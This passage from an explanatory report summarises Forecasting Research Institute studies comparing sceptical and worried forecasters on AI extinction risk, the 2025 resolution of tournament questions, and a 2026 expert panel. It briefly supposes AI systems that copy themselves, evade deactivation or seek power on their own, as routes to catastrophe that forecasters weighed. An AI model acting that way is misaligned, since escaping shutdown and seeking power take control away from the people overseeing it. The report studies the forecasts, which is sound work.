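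Evidence can bear on the question before 2030 without settling it. A yes requires all three abilities, so a test in which a model copied itself would cover only part of the question. If such evidence persuaded both Blake and Yael that the chance of a yes was 60%, Yael's forecast would rise to about 26.1% and Blake's to 0.21%, and the gap would widen to 25.9 points. The institute's 2025 findings on AI progress are less direct evidence. AI had improved faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the three abilities somewhat more likely by 2030, but the tests behind that finding measured mathematics, general knowledge and reading, not whether a model could evade deactivation.

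### What each group thought the other had to prove

The sceptics and the worried group both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and so bore the burden of proof. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group thought it would be extraordinary for humanity to keep going alongside something more intelligent, given how many large animals disappeared after humans arrived.

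One worried participant, Teshi, described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure". The sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a low chance of extinction. The worried group listed the things that would have to go right and got a low chance of survival.

The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that the future is hard to predict. But unpredictability is an awkward basis for a forecast as low as 0.12%. If the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that the worried group's 20% was right, that alone would add 0.2%, which is more than his whole forecast. He might answer that he has specific reasons to reject the 20%, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places. His low forecast would then depend on those reasons, because general humility about forecasting would raise it.

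The groups also trusted different people. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts. Riley would go from 30% down to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and up to 33.8% if they did not. Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so finding out should on average leave the two further apart. The sceptics would pay more attention if superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected to be convinced by whatever convinced people they trusted, rather than deferring to their own side.

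### Where the sceptics were worried too

The disagreement shrank when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Their list included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median probability of at least one of these.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
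| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows for separate periods don't add up to the last row because they are medians of different answers.)

The sceptics' 7.6% is about sixty times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe over the same period. Someone who read only the lower figure might conclude that they thought AI nearly harmless. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study, one reader objected to the attention it gave to extinction, which he considered about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

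Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, the sceptics with 90% confidence and the worried group with 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people for a long time, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that somebody would develop such AI by 2100 but society would not use it widely, and the worried group gave 4%.

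The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 at 1%, and the median worried participant put it at 32%. But several sceptics did not think a low probability justified doing nothing. One called a 1% risk high, and another said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The disagreement may therefore matter less to a government than to the participants, unless the precaution is too expensive for a 1% risk to justify.

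### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the first outcomes from the 2022 tournament, covering the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Four concerned AI progress, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
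|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2022, the superforecasters expected the gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030.

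Each row favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The four results aren't independent, since the same improvements in language models probably raised all four scores. The combined odds are therefore much closer to those from a single result than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their more accurate forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

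Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the present trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will do well on such questions but would give no warning of a disaster.

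Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Critics therefore can't use the superforecasters' skill to justify preferring their 0.38% to the experts' 3%, and the experts' better results on AI don't justify the opposite preference for people giving a warning. The resolved questions tested how well people predicted test scores and prices over three years. None of the existential catastrophes had happened in that time, which was the likely outcome under both forecasts.

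Faster progress may also do little to settle the argument about extinction. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. Sceptics who already expected very capable AI this century based their low forecasts mainly on what goals such systems would have, how people would respond, and how hard it is to kill everyone.

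More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what share of the total risk of a global catastrophe they attribute to AI. The median answer was 67% if AI improves rapidly and roughly 30% if it improves slowly. If the risk from everything else is the same in both cases, the AI risk is nearly five times as large with rapid progress. The speed of progress therefore seems to matter to these experts, but we can't infer the size of the risk from a share. An expert who put the total risk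 at 1% and one who put it at 30% could both attribute two-thirds of it to AI.

Those who gave AI a larger share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other main dangers were substantial in their own right. Part of this disagreement may be about how to classify disasters. Two experts could agree on the chance of a nuclear war in which both sides use AI to choose targets, but disagree about whether to count it as an AI disaster or a nuclear one.

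Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. This matters for the 2023 sceptics' argument, which relied partly on society responding well to early signs of danger. A restriction would support that argument only if it worked, and governments might also impose one because the danger had turned out larger than the sceptics thought.

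A reader of the post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* urged the institute to look for cruxes instead of collecting numbers, because he doubted that experts' probabilities were reliable enough. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An inspector with thirty years of good measurements and a visitor with no information might both say that a dam has a 1% chance of failing, but they would answer those questions very differently. The sceptics' 0.12% is ambiguous in the same way. It combines evidence against extinction, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, with a lack of evidence for it, since nobody had shown them an AI seeking power on its own. Their opponents can't tell from the number alone how much it depends on each.
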